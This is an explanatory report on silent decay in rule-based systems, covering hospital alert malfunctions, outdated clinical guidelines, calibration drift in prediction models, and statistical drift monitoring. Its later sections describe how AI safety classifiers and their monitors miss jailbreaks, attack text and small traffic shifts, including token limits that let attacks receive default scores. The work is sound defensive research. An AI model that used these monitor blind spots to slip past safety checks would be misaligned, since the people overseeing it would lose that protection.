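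The estimate of 1.2 a year is based on only four events, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3. The true rate is probably higher than 1.2, because the researchers did not check alerts whose graphs looked normal. An alert that had never worked properly could have a steady firing rate, and a slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert is easy to overlook. The study also included only alerts that were still active when the researchers collected the data, so it would have missed any that the hospital had retired because they had stopped working.

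Even a low failure rate can leave several alerts broken at once if nobody notices. The two silent failures at the Brigham lasted 2.8 years on average. If 1.2 alerts broke each year and each stayed broken that long, a hospital would have about three broken alerts at any time (1.2 × 2.8 ≈ 3.4).

Finding the cause years later was often impossible, because the hospital's software overwrote the old version of an alert whenever someone edited it, although it had an option to keep previous versions. Two of the nine unclassified anomalies in Kassakian (2016), *Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions*, a thesis on the same data, show that staff could also lose track of an alert and set out to build a similar one. One alert reminded doctors to order regular blood tests for patients on certain antipsychotic drugs, and its rate had dropped from 60–100 firings a month to 10–20. The psychiatry department's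 contact for such software had never heard of it, and the department was trying to create a new alert for some of the same tests. The other alert told doctors that patients with a particular insurer had to go to a particular team. It stopped in September 2012, and in late 2015 an analyst built a very similar alert without knowing that the old one existed.

More recent studies also find malfunctions, but they don't establish how common they are. In *A two-phase framework leveraging user feedback and systemic validation*, Zhao, Wang and Afra (2025) combined user reports with systematic checks of the data at 14 Canadian hospitals and other acute care facilities over two years. They found seven types of malfunction and a general rate below 2%, with more malfunctions when facilities were installing or upgrading a record system. This fits the American survey, where upgrades were one of the two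 leading causes.

*Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight malfunctions in a single alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure, twice as many as Kassakian and colleagues confirmed in 226 alerts. The alert was part of a clinical trial, so researchers were reading patients' charts and collecting doctors' comments as well as checking firing reports, and they found the faults mainly through the charts and comments. This suggests that graphs of firing rates miss many faults. But it is weak evidence of how often a working alert decays, because most of the faults came from designing or building the alert, and some appeared during its development.

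### Ordinary changes that nobody connects to an alert

In most of these hospital cases, somebody at the hospital knew about the change on the day it happened, whereas spammers have reason to hide new tricks from the people who write the filters. The Portland hospital announced the closure of the cancer clinic's software department in its system for notifying analysts of changes. But that system produced more than 200 notices a month, each analyst had to work out which ones affected their own alerts, and nobody connected the closure with the height alert.

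Wright and colleagues recommend software that shows, before anyone changes a code, which alerts and other tools use it. This would probably have saved the amiodarone alert, which a search for code 40 would have found. It would not necessarily help when a new code appears, because no existing rule refers to it yet. That is how the carbamazepine alert missed patients on the brand Equetro. An analyst discovered that failure by looking at prescriptions for each drug in the rule. Prescriptions for another brand, Tegretol-XR, had suddenly dropped because doctors were switching to Equetro.

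Hospitals often focus their checks on new alerts. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), participants praised their organisation's process for creating alerts, which included running each one in "silent mode" first. In this mode, the software records when an alert would have fired but doesn't show it to clinicians. Silent testing is a good way to find a wrong age limit or a missing drug, but it would not have prevented the amiodarone failure, because that alert worked correctly until the code changed.

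Sometimes the change leaves no trace in the software. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted clinicians' work at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, from January to June 2023. One warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection, and in April staff began overriding it far more often. Technicians found no error in its logic and no change to the live system. The increase came around the time the Mayo Clinic ended its universal COVID-19 mask requirement. Interviews pointed to several contributing factors, so the new mask policy may not be the whole explanation.

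Al Wahsh and colleagues looked for alerts that staff had overridden, which is a sensible way to find the ones that waste the most time. But staff can only override an alert that appears, so an alert that had stopped firing before January 2023 would not have been in their data.

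## How long clinical guidelines and prediction rules stay valid

The amiodarone alert broke when a drug's code changed. A medical rule can also become wrong while still running as written, as happened with the warning against cephalosporins for patients with a penicillin allergy. People can notice this kind of decay only by comparing the rule with new studies or patient outcomes.

Hospitals base many alerts on clinical guidelines, published recommendations on how to prevent, diagnose or treat a condition. Other alerts use a prediction rule, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of an outcome, such as dying after an operation, from age, test results and other features.

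### Survival times of medical advice

Researchers have estimated how long clinical guidelines stay valid using survival analysis, a method best known from studies of how long patients live. They record when each guideline was published and when new evidence outdated it. If a guideline is still valid when the study ends, they count it as having lasted at least that long, so they don't have to wait for every guideline to expire.

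Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, assessed 17 guidelines still in circulation that a US government agency had published in the 1990s. They surveyed 170 members of the original expert panels, of whom 71% replied, and searched for evidence up to March 2000. According to the agency's summary, *Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002), a guideline deserved withdrawal if new evidence cast doubt on a key recommendation or created the need for a new one. If the key recommendations still held but others needed changes, the agency could keep the guideline and add the new evidence.

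Seven guidelines needed larger changes, including those on depression, heart failure and cataracts. Six needed smaller changes, and three were still valid, two on pressure ulcers and one on cardiac rehabilitation. The team could reach no conclusion about the last one. After 3.6 years, 90% of the guidelines were still valid, and after 5.8 years, half were out of date.

Shekelle and colleagues recommended reassessing guidelines every three years. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, they based this on the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the 3.6-year figure, which is 2.6 years. Three years is therefore slightly longer than this reasoning supports. The recommendation also rests on 17 guidelines from one agency, and *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* notes that nobody had validated the method for judging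 which were obsolete.

Guidelines rely on systematic reviews, which gather the trials on a question and often combine their results. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania and colleagues followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, looking for two kinds of signal that a review needed updating. The first was that adding new trials changed whether a main result was statistically significant, or changed the size of the effect by at least half. The second was that later sources differed in wording from the review, for example by including new information about harm. These sources included what Shojania calls pivotal trials, which had at least three times as many participants as the previous largest trial or appeared in one of five leading medical journals.

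A signal appeared for 57 of the reviews, and the median time without one was 5.5 years. But 23% had a signal within two years of publication, and 7% had one before publication. Much of this early ageing happened between the search for trials and publication, a gap with a median of 1.3 years for reviews in journals. Only 11% had a signal within two years of the end of the search. It therefore makes sense to set the review date for a rule based on such a review by counting from the search.

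The team proposed no fixed interval. Reviews on cardiovascular topics aged faster, but nothing about a review reliably predicted a signal within two years. A two-year schedule would therefore miss many early signals, while a shorter one would take a lot of staff time for reviews that hadn't changed. The team thought watching for new trials was more promising.

*Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* repeats the well-known figure that 20% of recommendations become outdated within three years. The figure comes from Spanish researchers who followed 113 recommendations from four national guidelines on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. They repeated the original literature searches and counted a recommendation as outdated from the date the first study that could trigger an update was published.

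| | US guidelines | Systematic reviews | Spanish recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number studied | 17 | 100 | 113 |
| Still valid after one year | – | 96% from search, 85% from publication | 92% from search |
| Still valid after two years | – | 89% from search, 77% from publication | 86% from search |
| Later figures | 90% after 3.6 years | – | 81% after three years, 78% after four |
| Half out of date after | 5.8 years | 5.5 years from publication | Not reached |
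| Proposed review | Every three years | No fixed interval | Search for new evidence every 6 to 12 months |

A guideline contains many recommendations, so it should need an update before most of its recommendations do. Yet 90% of the American guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years, while only 81% of the Spanish recommendations were after three. This is probably because the Spanish team searched more thoroughly and set a lower threshold for an update. Two thirds of the 69 studies it counted as potential triggers changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation, but only one of the 113 recommendations, on drug treatment for depression, reversed direction. The clinicians and methodologists who judged the studies also agreed poorly on which ones mattered.

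A systematic review can also need an update without being wrong. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. By June 2017, Cochrane had updated 43% of them. Among 204 updates that combined trial results for a main outcome, only eight (4%) changed the conclusion. But 111 of the 204 had no new trials to add to that analysis, so a change was unlikely. The reviews Cochrane didn't update may also differ from those it did.

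For a static rule, the survival times therefore indicate how often someone should review the rule more than how often it is wrong. A general alert such as "consider this drug" can remain correct after several new trials have changed the estimate of how well the drug works. Smaller changes in the evidence can make an alert wrong if it depends on a precise dose or age limit.

Looking for new evidence takes considerable work. Checking the four Spanish guidelines took 43 people a total of 1,171 hours, nearly half of them spent sorting search results. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* describes an update to a review of animal studies of nerve pain, for which researchers had to screen 11,000 publications from a three-year period.

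### Expiry dates that few organisations set

An organisation can avoid leaving old advice in circulation by giving it an expiry date. *Retiring a clinical guideline* (Larkin, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 handbooks from organisations that produce guidelines. Most called for deciding, about five to ten years after publication, whether to update or retire a guideline. The American College of Physicians goes further and treats every guideline as withdrawn after five years, or earlier if it has issued an update. If the American survival figures still apply, half of all guidelines would be out of date well before a ten-year limit.

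Handbooks from organisations that have thought about retiring guidelines probably give too favourable a picture of general practice. *Guideline organizations' guidance documents paper 7* (Ghazal, Khabsa and colleagues, 2026) examined the published procedures of 133 organisations. Four in five covered some part of updating, but only 12% of organisations had a set frequency for expiring guidelines, and only 5% specified how they would notify users of an update. A hospital that has turned a guideline into an alert may therefore not be told when the guideline changes.

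The status on an organisation's website can also mislead. If the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues advice on screening and prevention, decides to stop maintaining a topic, its website normally still lists the topic as "active" until at least five years after the original recommendation. Larkin and colleagues suggest that organisations keep a record of each retired guideline, clearly stating that it is retired and why. Germany's association of medical societies instead removes expired guidelines from its site. This stops new readers from finding them there, but doesn't change alerts that hospitals built from them years ago.

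There seems to be no reliable count of how many published guidelines are past their review date. In a 2007 survey by Shojania's team, six of 19 organisations that produced or funded systematic reviews said at least half of their reviews were out of date, but the survey did not concern guidelines. More recent evidence is indirect. *Finding a needle in a haystack*, a search for guidelines on the psychological care of cancer patients, excluded more guidelines for going ten years without an update than for any other reason. In Ethiopia, 87% of the doctors interviewed for *Barriers to and facilitators of adherence to evidence-based standard antimicrobial treatment guidelines* were concerned that the national treatment guidelines were not regularly updated. The doctors gave their impressions and did not check dates, and neither study covers guidelines in general.

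### Living guidelines

Developers keep a living guideline current by continually searching for evidence and changing individual recommendations when the evidence justifies it, instead of issuing fixed editions. Many organisations adopted this approach during the COVID-19 pandemic, when knowledge about treatment was changing too quickly for ordinary guidelines to keep up.

*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* applied survival analysis to 1,182 recommendations from 26 of these guidelines. The median lifespan was 739 days, or about two years, both overall and for recommendations on how to organise services. It was 354 days for recommendations about treatments and other interventions, and 368 days for those about diagnosis. An alert based on one of the treatment recommendations would therefore have had an even chance of no longer matching its source within a year.

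However, these lifespans ended when an organisation updated or withdrew the recommendation, so they reflect editorial decisions as well as new evidence. An organisation might withdraw many recommendations on one day because it was closing its COVID-19 programme. The lifespans also come from a new disease that doctors knew little about at first, so they are a poor guide to how long advice on conditions such as high blood pressure will last.

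A living guideline goes out of date like any other once its developers stop maintaining it. When the American College of Physicians retires a topic from living status, it publishes a notice in its journal with a brief reason. Without this notice, users might assume that someone was still checking the evidence.

### When predicted deaths no longer match real ones

A prediction rule can go wrong without any new trial. Suppose that a rule gives 1,000 heart patients an average risk of death of 5%, so it predicts 50 deaths. If 50 patients die, the rule is well calibrated on average: its predictions agree with what happened. Ten years later, care has improved, and only 25 of 1,000 similar patients die. The rule still predicts 50. Statisticians often express this as a ratio:

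observed deaths ÷ predicted deaths = 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5

This gradual loss of agreement is called calibration drift. The rule may still rank patients correctly, so its AUC may not reveal the drift, as with the probes after a model update.

The drift matters when doctors act on the predicted risk itself. If an alert fires at a predicted risk of 10% and the rule predicts twice the true risk, the alert also fires for patients whose real risk is 5%. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give the example of doctors offering a prostate biopsy to every man whose predicted risk of a high-grade tumour is at least 10%. A rule that overestimates risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies. If the rule underestimates risk, some men with high-grade tumours would not be offered a biopsy.

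### EuroSCORE

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, is one of the best-documented cases of calibration drift. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, European researchers built the first version in 1999 from the records of 14,781 patients at 128 centres. That version added up points for each risk factor. In 2003 they used the same data to build a second version, the logistic EuroSCORE, because the first tended to underestimate the risk of the sickest patients.

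*Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* compared the logistic version's predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011.

| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Operations that were only a coronary bypass | 67.5% | 51.2% |
| Predicted deaths | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Observed ÷ predicted | 0.76 | 0.37 |

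By the end of the study period, EuroSCORE predicted about 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

EuroSCORE already fitted British patients poorly at the start of the study, when it predicted about a third too many deaths. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths then fell from 0.76 to 0.37. It fell more steeply than the death rate because surgeons were also operating on older patients and doing fewer simple bypasses. EuroSCORE correctly rated these patients as higher risk, but it did not account for better care. Among patients with the same score, the risk of death roughly halved over the decade. Some of that apparent improvement could come from hospitals recording risk factors more completely, which would raise the predictions without any change in the patients.

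The drift also affects checks on hospitals, since analysts use such scores to allow for how sick each hospital's patients were. A hospital with a ratio of 0.6 at the end of the period would appear to have 40% fewer deaths than expected, although its ratio would be about 1.6 times the national one. Someone using the old score to look for dangerous hospitals could easily overlook it.

In 2012 a larger project produced EuroSCORE II from data on 22,381 patients at 154 centres in 43 countries. *Is EuroSCORE II still a reliable predictor for cardiac surgery mortality*, a study from Milan, cites several papers suggesting that the new version now overestimates risk too. But *Early Mortality in Reoperative Cardiac Surgery* found that EuroSCORE II underestimated risk in patients having repeat heart surgery. About 46% more of them died than it predicted, though it still ranked them well by risk, with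 an AUC of 0.80.

The underestimate was larger in *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*, which covers 1,486 patients at a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level between January 2019 and February 2026. EuroSCORE II predicted that 3.1% would die, but 7.9% did. It predicted too few deaths in every full year, with no significant trend, so it seems never to have suited the centre rather than to have decayed there. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths can't show whether the patients were sicker in ways the rule didn't account for or whether their care was worse.

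At the same centre, the old points-based EuroSCORE was closer to the actual death toll: 1.5 patients died for each death it predicted, compared with 2.5 for EuroSCORE II. In 2019 and 2025, the older version's predictions were almost exactly right. It predicts more deaths than its replacement, which happened to suit a hospital with a high death rate. A hospital replacing an old rule with a new one should therefore first test both on its own recent patients.

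### Which prediction models drift least

If some kinds of model stay accurate longer than others, a hospital could choose one that needs less maintenance. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, tested this with models for sudden loss of kidney function in hospital patients. They built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested them, unchanged, on each of the next nine years.

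All seven models still ranked patients by risk, with an AUC of around 0.75, but they increasingly overpredicted that risk. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. If nothing else had changed, a model that fitted perfectly in 2003 would have predicted about a quarter too many cases by the end.

Overprediction grew over time in the regression models, which give each risk factor a fixed weight. It stayed small and stable in the neural network and in the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Both can represent combinations of risk factors that a simple regression leaves out. This may help when the mix of patients changes, but it can't fully protect a model when treatment lowers everyone's risk.

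*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis covering the same kidney models, also tests models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Among these, one form of regression, which used a penalty to keep the weights small, drifted about as little as the random forest. A regression model therefore does not always need more maintenance than a random forest.

Later evidence is mixed. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of prediction methods, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while the random forest and another tree-based method had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. A slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. In another study in the review, logistic regression was poorly calibrated, with a slope as high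 as 1.567. These results do not directly contradict the kidney study's finding on overprediction, because a model can have a perfect slope and still predict too many cases overall. But they are a good reason to check a model's calibration whatever its type.

Drift does not always affect treatment decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tested models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium across several hospitals. Calibration shifted for some of the sepsis and delirium models, but the AUCs stayed stable. The shifts made no difference to the models' usefulness, measured by weighing correct alerts against false alarms at different thresholds.

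Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* that heart surgery models need either periodic refitting, which recalculates their weights using data from newer patients, or a design that updates the weights continuously. Davis and colleagues advised against relying only on a fixed schedule of one or two updates a year, because drift can speed up between updates.

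Refitting also carries a risk when doctors already act on a model's predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk of kidney injury each. Without the warning, 20 would develop it, but doctors adjust their treatment and only ten do. The model now seems to overpredict by a factor of two, although 20% was the correct risk without the extra care. If the hospital refits it, similar patients will get a predicted risk of 10%, the alert may stop firing for them, and the injuries it was preventing could return. Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patients without treatment.

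## Warning signs in firing rates and scores

A hospital can eventually check a prediction rule against which patients died. People who run a spam filter or a guard model can seldom do the same, because nobody reads most of the messages it lets through. However, their software can record how often each rule fires and what score a classifier gives each message, without anyone deciding which messages were harmful. These records are easy to keep and can reveal some kinds of decay within hours, but other kinds leave them almost unchanged.

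### The same firing rate with six times as many misses

Suppose that a filter screens 1,000,000 messages a month and never raises a false alarm.

| | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 10,000 (1%) | 15,000 (1.5%) |
| Coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Hits | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Misses | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Firing rate per 1,000 messages | 9 | 9 |

The firing rate is the same in both months because, without false alarms, it is the product of two quantities that the operator doesn't know:

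firing rate = harmful share × coverage

1% × 90% = 1.5% × 60% = 0.9%

A filter's firing rate can hold steady while the filter catches a smaller share of harmful material, if the amount of that material grows. The two changes only need to cancel roughly for normal variation to hide the difference. They may also tend to occur together, since a spammer whose new spelling gets through has a reason to send more. A falling rate can mean that the filter is missing more or that people are sending less harmful material. A listed word that becomes popular in a harmless sense can also hide a decline, by producing false alarms that replace lost hits one for one.

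Firing rates for individual rules are more informative when some rules decay and others don't. For example, a filter may have one rule for pill advertisements and one for loan scams, while spammers change only the wording of the pill advertisements.

| | Harmful, first month | Hits, first month | Harmful, later month | Hits, later month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill rule | 5,000 | 4,500 | 7,000 | 1,800 |
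| Loan rule | 5,000 | 4,500 | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,000 | 15,000 | 9,000 |

The total is still 9,000, but the pill rule now fires 60% less often, which is a reason to check recent pill advertisements. The wording may have changed, or spammers may have switched to advertising loans. If both kinds of spam had grown to 7,500 messages and both rules had dropped to 60% coverage, each rule would still have fired 4,500 times, and the separate rates wouldn't have revealed the drop in coverage either.

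Single rules also fire less often than the whole filter, so their rates take longer to interpret. A rule that normally fires 1,000 times a day has almost certainly failed if it does not fire for a day. A rule that fires at random, once a month on average, still has about a 5% chance of not firing for three months (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

### Statistical tests on hospital alerts

In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested six automated methods for finding unusual changes in firing rates. They used four alerts from Brigham and Women's Hospital known to have malfunctioned. These alerts covered lead tests, aspirin, amiodarone, and pneumococcal vaccination for adults with weakened immune systems.

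Three of the models (Poisson, Bayesian and hierarchical divisive) look for points where the pattern of counts changes. ARIMA predicts each count from earlier ones and flags counts far from the prediction. SHESD removes regular cycles and then looks for extreme values. EDM looks for lasting shifts using medians, which a few unusual days barely affect. All the models except EDM detected anomalies in the lead and vaccination alerts, and EDM detected them in the amiodarone alert. The abstract lists no detection for the aspirin alert, although users had reported that fault almost at once.

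No single model is named for all four alerts, so a hospital would probably need more than one. The amiodarone result is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because that alert's firing rate fell slowly for years and then jumped when staff corrected the rule. A model that analyses the whole history could detect the jump more easily than the decline, but the jump appears only after the hospital has fixed the problem.

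Kassakian and colleagues found in Portland that an anomaly is not necessarily a malfunction. The models can detect an unusual pattern of counts, but someone then has to check whether anything is broken.

A monitor has to work as the data arrive to be useful. *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, by Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, therefore aims to calculate a new score with every new count. A related paper, *Change-Point Detection for Monitoring Clinical Decision Support Systems* by Liu, Wright and colleagues, measures how long detection takes. Its method accounts for the weekly pattern in hospital work and compares three explanations for each day's count: nothing has changed, the day was a one-off, or the count has moved to a new level. One unusual day fits the last two explanations equally well, so the method needs the next day's count to distinguish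 them.

The team tested the method on 22 known changes in 14 alerts. With the false-alarm rate set to 1% of normal days, the method took an average of 3.3 days to detect a change. At 5%, it took 1.2 days. These averages count each undetected change as 14 days.

The Brigham had 201 active alerts when Wright and colleagues plotted their firing rates, so a false-alarm rate of 1% a day would have given staff about two false alarms to investigate every day, or about ten at the 5% setting. Somebody already knew about the 22 changes, and these were probably larger than average.

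Liu and colleagues then took stretches of data without known changes and multiplied the counts from the midpoint onwards. The next table compares the average delay in days, across all settings from strictest to loosest, with the delay when scores are assigned at random.

| Change in daily firings | New method | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.28 | 2.37 |
| Rose by half | 0.68 | 1.97 |
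| Rose by a fifth | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Halved | 0.50 | 2.36 |
| Fell by a third | 0.94 | 2.16 |
| Fell by a sixth | 2.17 | 2.19 |

The method did no better than chance at detecting a one-sixth drop in firings. This is a serious limitation, because a hospital alert that loses a sixth of its firings may be missing one in six of the patients who need it. The simulated changes were also all sudden. A drop of the same size spread over two years would be even harder to detect within two weeks.

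### Adding up small differences

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better suited to small changes that last. Each day, it adds the shortfall from the expected count, minus a small allowance for normal variation, and returns to zero whenever the total would become negative:

new total = max(0, old total + expected count − actual count − allowance)

Suppose a rule normally fires 100 times a day, give or take about ten, and the average drops to 95. A single day with 95 firings is unremarkable. But a running total of each day's shortfall from 100, minus an allowance of 2 a day, grows by an average of 3 a day and reaches an alarm threshold of 150 after about 50 days.

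*Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* applies this method to prescribing in England. It tracks each practice's rank among other practices instead of its raw figures, so a seasonal change that affects all of them largely cancels out. Some of the changes it flagged took a year or more. A hospital group could compare the same alert across its hospitals in this way, but it would miss a fault that a shared software update caused in all of them.

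A CUSUM can find a slow decline only if the expected count stays fixed. Suppose a rule fires 2% less often each month. If staff compare each month only with the previous one, they will see a 2% drop each time and probably ignore it. After three years, the rule will fire less than half as often as it did at the start (0.98³⁶ ≈ 0.48). But a fixed expected count also goes out of date as the number of patients or messages changes, so somebody has to decide when to accept a new one.

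### Comparing old and new scores

A classifier scores every message, including those it lets through, so scores contain more information than firing rates. With a threshold of 0.5, typical scores for passed messages can rise from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the firing rate.

The sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a standard way to find such changes:

1. Save a set of scores from a period when the classifier was working well, for example 100 scores.
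2. Take the 100 most recent scores.
3. For every possible score, work out what share of each set is at or below it, and find the largest difference between the two shares.
4. Raise an alarm if that difference exceeds a threshold.
5. When the next message arrives, add its score to the recent set, drop the oldest one and repeat the comparison.

If 90% of the saved scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, the difference at that point is 0.30. The test needs no labels and responds to any change in the scores, whether or not the classifier is making more mistakes.

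*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this method on four safety classifiers. Each of the 800 runs began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, most of them harmful. A run counted as a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm after the change, with none before it and none on a separate stream of harmless prompts. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs, but only 86.8% met this standard. In the other 106, the alarm came too early or the monitor also reacted to the harmless stream.

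With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average. The table shows the number of prompts before detection for four of the five kinds of change, averaged over window sizes of 100 and 200.

| Classifier | Reworded harmful prompts | Prompts in Singlish | Published jailbreaks | Machine-generated attack text | False alarms on harmless streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 | 9.5% |
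| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 | 8.0% |

Singlish is an informal variety of English spoken in Singapore, and jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's restrictions. Classifiers differ, so it makes sense to test a monitor on the one it will be used with.

These results are weak evidence about decay, because the traffic changed from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. A classifier that works correctly will give the harmful prompts high scores and so trigger the alarm. Leong acknowledges that the experiment measures detection of an artificial change in scores, not detection of a loss of accuracy.

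A smaller experiment tested a more relevant case, using 22 prompts with attack text that had made DeBERTa score harmful requests as safe. DeBERTa's monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs, since most of their scores looked like those of harmless prompts. The small number of prompts explains some of these failures. Llama Guard gave most of the same prompts high scores, yet its monitor detected them in only 14 of 40 runs.

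Comparing the scores of two classifiers can help detect attacks that get past one of them. Of 49 attacks that got past DeBERTa, Llama Guard flagged 37. This works less well if both classifiers miss the same attacks, as they might with a new code word that neither has seen.

### When only a little of the traffic changes

Harmful messages are usually a small share of traffic. In a simulation by Leong, the KS test detected a change reliably only when at least 20% of messages were of the new kind. A CUSUM detected a change when 4% were new, after about 930 messages.

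In the example of 1,000,000 messages, the extra 5,000 misses are 0.5% of traffic. A window of 100 messages would contain, on average, 0.5 more messages that the filter misses. If the scores of harmless messages and hits stay the same, the difference measured by the KS test could be at most 0.005. With hundreds of thousands of scores in each set, a difference that small could be statistically significant, but so could an ordinary change in what people write about.

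Harmless variation causes false alarms even at the smaller scale. When Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and conversations, the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold using a realistic mixture of prompts should reduce these false alarms, but a higher threshold also makes small changes harder to detect.

### A recovery step that failed silently

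Leong also tested a way to adapt to new traffic after an alarm without newly labeled messages. The system gives each message a set of possible labels, which can contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. The set is meant to include the correct label 90% of the time. If it contains both labels or neither, the classification is uncertain, and a person could check the message.

The system sets its cut-offs using stored examples with known labels. After an alarm, it gives more weight to the examples that resemble the new traffic. It estimates how similar each example is by training a second classifier to tell old messages from new ones.

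For three of the four classifiers, that second classifier separated old traffic from new perfectly. No stored example resembled the new traffic, so the system gave every example the same minimum weight, which has almost the same effect as no weighting, and it showed no error message. On the published jailbreaks, Llama Guard's sets included the correct label 89% of the time before the change and 54% afterwards. The recovery step added only two percentage points.

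The failure came largely from how many numbers represent each message. Llama Guard uses 4,096, and with only a few hundred messages it is easy to find some combination that separates any two groups. After Leong compressed these to 32 numbers, the figure rose to 89% again. The same fix helped ShieldGemma, but recovery was tested only on the jailbreaks. The stored examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, which makes even the successes hard to interpret. An operator who uses this method should at least check whether all the weights have become equal.

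### Estimating when a guard is wrong

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor something closer to accuracy. Their system reads a guard model's activations with two small probes, one for messages the guard has labeled safe and one for those it has labeled unsafe. Each probe estimates the probability that the guard's verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. The system reverses any verdict that is more likely wrong than right.

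The system also uses these estimates as a warning signal. It counts how often they suggest a doubtful verdict and uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test to detect a lasting increase, tracking safe and unsafe verdicts separately. Sandoval and Topcu point out that a guard's block rate can't reveal the harmful messages it misses, because those messages don't add to the number of blocks. A probe might still find signs of harm in the activations behind a "safe" verdict.

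They tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm left out of the probes' training. Each run began with 2,000 messages of normal traffic. The share from the new category rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 messages. They ran each category ten times, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. At that point, about 7,300 messages had passed since the new category first appeared, and about 420 of them belonged to it.

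The test on the guard's activations detected all 100 changes, but it raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without any new category. A KS test on the guard's ordinary scores also detected all 100 changes, at a median share of 13.4%, and had no false alarms in 90 runs. For detection alone, the simpler test therefore looks at least as good, and it doesn't require access to the guard's activations.

The probes are more useful for the repair that follows. Monitoring needs no labels, but training the probes and making each repair do. In these tests, a language model labeled the messages using the written policy. After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent messages, retrains the probes and checks the result on another 300. If the check fails, the operator can label more, up to four batches. The median was 600 labels per alarm and the maximum was 1,500. At one minute per message, a person would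 need ten hours to label the median case.

Updating the probes with a limited number of labels repaired 79 of 100 cases. The procedure's next step for the other 21 was to retrain the guard, but when Sandoval and Topcu repeated the test without the limit on labels, updating the probes was enough in 11 of them. However, a case counted as repaired if coverage was no more than five percentage points below its earlier level and wrongful blocking no more than five points above. Coverage improved in only 44 of the 79 cases, and the median change was 1.4 points, so many of the others had little to repair.

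Sandoval and Topcu also ran five longer tests in which they introduced several new categories one after another. After each repair, the traffic that had caused the alarm counted as normal. Two of the tests ended when a new category, material harm in one and fraud in the other, caused no alarm. Nobody labelled messages without an alarm, so nobody could tell whether the new traffic was doing damage.

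The average of these estimates equals the guard's true error rate only while the probes are well calibrated for current traffic, and drift can undo that calibration. If neither the guard nor the probe detects a new code word, both will classify the message as safe.

### Sudden breaks and slow replacement

Firing rates and scores work best as warning signs when something breaks all at once, such as a data connection, a laboratory code or the model that a probe reads. Filters that use a reasoning model, which writes out hidden working before it answers, can also fail suddenly. If the operator sets the output limit too low, the model reaches it before giving a score, and the software may record a default score instead. With a limit of 16 tokens (words or parts of words), Leong got no valid scores from three such models, including OpenAI's o3. A monitor would easily detect this, since every message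 would get the same score.

A less severe token limit is harder to notice. o3 gave a valid score to half of the harmless prompts at 46 tokens, but needed 117 tokens to do so for half of the harmful prompts with attack text. With a limit between those figures, most harmless prompts would get a normal score while most of these attacks would get the default score.

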